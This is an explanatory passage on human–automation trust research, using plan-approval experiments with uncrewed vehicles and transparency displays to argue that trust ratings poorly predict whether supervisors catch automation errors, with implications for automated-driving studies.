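The paper's main behavioural measure, the "agreement fraction", was higher among people who had started with ten successes. The paper treats it as a measure of trust, but it is defined as the share of videos in which a person made the correct decision, either taking over when the car was going to fail or leaving it alone when the car was going to cope. A person who never took over would score 95%, 80% or 70%, depending on the number of failures. The group that started with ten successes may therefore have scored higher because they rarely intervened and the car usually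 coped, rather than because they were better at recognising failures.

### Why a perfect correlation wouldn't be enough

Even if trust predicted reliance perfectly, it might not predict correct decisions. In a hypothetical example, three supervisors each review the same 100 plans, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad.

| | Ann | Bea | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0–10) | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Plans accepted | 70 | 80 | 90 |
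| Good plans accepted (of 80) | 64 | 69 | 74 |
| Bad plans rejected (of 20) | 14 | 9 | 4 |
| Decision accuracy | 78% | 78% | 78% |

The correlation between trust and reliance is 1, yet all three supervisors are equally accurate. Each would have scored slightly higher, 80%, by accepting every plan without looking at it. Patton notes that in real experiments, too, people often make the human–automation team less accurate than the automation alone.

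Ann is the most useful supervisor if bad plans are dangerous, because she stops 14 of them and Cat stops only four. An employer could not learn this from either the trust ratings or the overall accuracy.

Bea accepts 80% of the plans, which matches the share of all plans that are good, but she lets through 11 of the 20 bad ones. Patton calls such a match between the rate of reliance and the automation's reliability "probability matching". The match makes her reliance look ideal, but someone who accepted 80% of the plans at random would show the same match and be right only 68% of the time.

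### Approving plans for uncrewed vehicles

In a plan-approval experiment, software proposes a plan and a person accepts or rejects it. The researchers know which plans are good, so they can score each decision. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, includes six experiments in which people responded to the automation's proposals. In some, participants chose among plans for defending a base with uncrewed land, air and sea vehicles. In another, participants acted as air traffic controllers and accepted or rejected advice for keeping aircraft apart.

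Mercado and colleagues published an influential experiment with uncrewed vehicles in 2016. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that giving people in that experiment more information about the software's reasoning made their decisions more accurate and raised their trust, without slowing them down or increasing their workload.

Tatasciore, Loft and their colleagues have since run a series of similar experiments, mainly at the University of Western Australia. On each mission, the participant chooses one of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. The right choice depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle, and the importance of each criterion varies between missions. Conditions such as rain along the route can change how a vehicle scores on these criteria. A program called the Recommender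 labels one vehicle Plan A, and the participant either accepts Plan A or picks the other vehicle.

The basic display shows how the Recommender weighted the three criteria. The fuller display also shows which vehicle it rated better on each one, with bar graphs of the calculation and symbols for the conditions included in it. If the calculation leaves out the rain, the rain symbol appears on the map but not in the graph. A participant can catch this error by comparing the two, much as a driver might notice that a cyclist on the road has no box on the display.

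| | 2024 experiment | 2025, first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 131 students | 73 students |
| Missions | 100 with each display, in separate blocks | 50 with each display, mixed together, and 50 where participants chose |
| Wrong recommendations | 25% | 20% |
| Accuracy with the fuller display | Higher | No improvement |
| Decision time with the fuller display | Shorter | Shorter |

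In the 2024 experiment, the fuller display increased both trust and accuracy, and reduced workload. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) did not replicate the accuracy gain, which is a bit surprising because it had enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as in the team's earlier studies. Perhaps mixing the displays removed the gain. Participants who had just seen an error on the fuller display might have looked for the same kind of error on the next mission, when they had only the basic display.

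When the researchers pooled all their experiments with this task, the fuller display did improve accuracy. It also reduced decision time and workload, and increased trust.

These results are encouraging for transparency, but according to Tatasciore and colleagues' 2024 paper, the gain in two earlier experiments in the series came more from accepting good recommendations than from rejecting bad ones. Suppose that 75 of 100 recommendations are good. If people accept 90% of the good ones instead of 80%, and still reject 60% of the bad ones, their accuracy rises from 75% to 82.5%, but they still accept ten bad recommendations. A driver whose supervision of a car improved in this way would intervene needlessly less often but would not prevent any more crashes.

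The same paper describes an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues that had a worse outcome. More transparency made people reject fewer bad recommendations and made them worse at telling good ones from bad. People may assume that somebody has checked a calculation because it is detailed.

People's beliefs about how reliable the automation is also affect whether they check it. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants knew before each block of missions how reliable the Recommender would be. The fuller display helped them reject bad advice when they knew reliability was low, but it didn't prevent them from accepting too much bad advice when they knew reliability was high. This is discouraging for automated cars, which must be highly reliable before they can be sold.

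The 2024 experiment also tested whether showing the Recommender's confidence helps. Half of the participants saw on each mission whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This made no overall difference to accuracy or trust, but when confidence was lower, participants took longer and rejected more bad recommendations and more good ones. In signal detection terms, that looks mostly like a change in criterion. Similarly, a path that changes colour when the planner's confidence is low could make drivers readier to intervene without making them any better at recognising a bad path.

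In the 2025 experiments, participants could sometimes choose which display to see. They chose the fuller one on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Having the choice didn't improve their accuracy.

### Where trust and accuracy part

Tatasciore and colleagues' 2025 paper describes an earlier experiment in which people either requested information about the software's reasoning when they wanted it or had to step through all of it in a fixed order. People who could request it reported higher trust and decided faster, but their decisions were about equally accurate. A researcher who measured only trust would have recommended letting people request information, without knowing that this had little effect on accuracy.

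*Teammates Instead of Tools* compared several levels of autonomy for uncrewed aircraft and found no significant difference in trust scores between them. But when people had only a veto, which presumably means that the software went ahead unless they objected, they showed signs of complacency in their decisions and in detecting the software's mistakes. Workload and stress were lower at the two highest levels of autonomy, so people at those levels may have felt that things were going well.

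Researchers don't agree on what kind of information raises trust. A report by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, describes one set of experiments in which trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, and another by Selkowitz and colleagues in which showing the software's reasoning raised trust but adding uncertainty didn't raise it further. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* also found no further gain in trust from uncertainty. The displays and tasks differed, so these results don't strictly contradict each other, but they make it risky to predict a new display's effect on trust from older ones.

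### Seeing how a model works

Showing people more of a system's workings may not help them spot its mistakes. In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that seeing the workings of statistical models that predicted apartment prices did not help people catch the models' large errors.

Newer research hasn't settled the matter. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. It classifies the effect of interventions such as explanations as positive in seven studies, negative in five, and absent or not explicit in six. This count ignores the studies' size and quality, and the interventions varied. Still, if explanations reliably helped people catch errors, positive results would probably be more common.

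The results may be mixed partly because people inspect an explanation only when they already doubt the conclusion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. In *Show me the evidence*, one participant reported having to check the AI's claims because they distrusted it. If drivers behave similarly, they'll study the displayed path most closely when the car already seems to be doing something odd, and least closely when everything looks normal, which is when silent failures often begin.

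Drivers may find it easier to compare a planned path with the road than to check a statistical model, because they already know what a collision looks like. Planned-path displays could therefore help despite the results for price predictions and fact-checking, but those results show that designers can't assume a benefit.

### Why ratings miss the errors

A supervisor's trust in a system can match its reliability even if she can't tell which plans to reject. Suppose she correctly believes that 80% of the Recommender's plans are good. If that is all she knows, her most accurate strategy is to accept every plan, including the bad ones. To do better, she has to notice something about the particular plan, such as the missing rain symbol. A questionnaire about the Recommender in general doesn't measure whether she notices such problems.

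Trust ratings are usually collected too late to capture how people respond when the automation is wrong. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, participants filled in the trust questionnaire only after making 120 decisions, at the end of a two-and-a-half-hour session. Their trust correlated strongly with how usable they found the system. The paper also reports moderate correlations between several other measures, such as usability and accepting good advice, but mentions none between trust and either accepting good advice or rejecting bad advice. A rating given that late probably reflects whether the session went smoothly more than what happened on the few missions where the Recommender was wrong.

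Trust ratings become less useful for predicting how drivers will respond to errors as those errors become rarer. If one manoeuvre in 1,000 is unsafe, a driver who rates her trust after a week is rating almost entirely good driving. Her high rating can be honest and reasonable but useless for predicting what she'll do about the next unsafe manoeuvre.

A driver's trust in automation can be appropriate in some situations and not in others, so Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by the variety of situations a driver has met, not by hours or kilometres. Driving ten thousand kilometres on motorways may raise a driver's overall trust rating without teaching them anything about how the automation handles roundabouts.

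Trust questionnaires may measure different things. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared trust scales and found that they measured two distinct constructs. A display could therefore raise trust on one scale but not another, and both results could be right. Walker and colleagues conclude that methods of measuring trust often lack objectivity, reliability and validity.

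Supervisors rely on automation for reasons other than trust. In Patton's experiments, people used the automation more when their trust in it was high compared with their confidence in themselves. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) explains that people may also depend more on automation when a task seems hard, even if they would judge better alone. Wickens and Dixon compare this to clinging to a life preserver made of concrete. However, a hard task may make the automation's errors more frequent and more obvious, which would reduce reliance.

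### What trust ratings are good for

Trust ratings are still worth collecting because some important decisions aren't about accepting or rejecting a particular plan. A person who refuses to get into a robotaxi never sees a displayed path, so there are no interventions to score. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, combined 40 studies in a single statistical model. Trust and attitudes predicted whether people intended to use AI, and finding AI useful increased acceptance through trust and attitudes. People who intend to use AI may not end up using it, but a manufacturer would reasonably want to know about both intention and use.

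Ratings may also predict behaviour better when people are free to choose. Patton cites Hoff and Bashir's theory that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have little freedom to decide or can't judge how much the automation is helping. A driver with two seconds to react has much less freedom than someone ordering a taxi, so if the theory is right, trust ratings should predict robotaxi bookings better than take-overs.

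Trust also matters for the supervisor's own sake. Patton argues that people who have to depend on a system they don't trust may become stressed and spend more time monitoring it, which can hurt their performance on other tasks. Two supervisors who make identical decisions could therefore differ in how stressed they are and how much time they spend monitoring.

Trust seems to be part of how people respond to a system's quality. Patton describes several studies in which more reliable automation led to more trust, which was associated with more reliance. So a change in trust ratings can be an early sign that behaviour will change, even if it is a poor measure of how much.

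### Measuring trust and decisions together

A good study of a planned-manoeuvre display should report at least five things for each version of the display:

- The share of unsafe plans that people stopped and the share of safe plans that they interrupted, along with the number of each, rather than a single figure such as the 87% accuracy in Swain and colleagues' photo experiment.
- The accuracy that people would achieve by never intervening.
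- Trust after safe plans and after unsafe ones, using the same questions each time.
- How long people took to decide, since a correct decision after the collision is worthless.
- Workload, and where people were looking.

A study should also establish what people would have done without the display. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone who agrees with an AI may simply have reached the same conclusion already. Most of the experiments they reviewed deal with this by having people decide first, then showing them the advice and letting them change their minds. That works for medical images or price estimates, but drivers don't have time to answer twice. In a simulator, researchers can instead give each driver similar hazards with and without the display.

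The timing of the trust question also matters, because an event's outcome can influence ratings given afterwards, as it may have done in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could avoid this by pausing the simulation to ask for a rating after the path appears but before the car acts. Asking "do you trust the car here?" could itself alert drivers to a problem, so researchers could ask on only some trials and check whether drivers decide differently on the others.

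Each person also needs to see enough unsafe plans. In the first of the 2025 experiments, about ten of the 50 recommendations with each display were wrong. That is enough to compare averages across 73 people, but not to assess any one person. A supervisor who catches 60% of unsafe plans on average would catch between four and eight of the ten in about 90% of sessions. Making unsafe plans more common would give a more precise score, but it could make people more likely to catch them, as Kosovicheva and colleagues found with road hazards. The experiments need to be longer instead.

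Researchers should also test people who will use the display. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices, and the participants in the 2024 and 2025 uncrewed-vehicle experiments were students. In the 2025 experiment, the students learned after each mission whether the Recommender had been right. Drivers rarely get such clear feedback, because a driver who brakes early may never find out whether the car would have stopped by itself.
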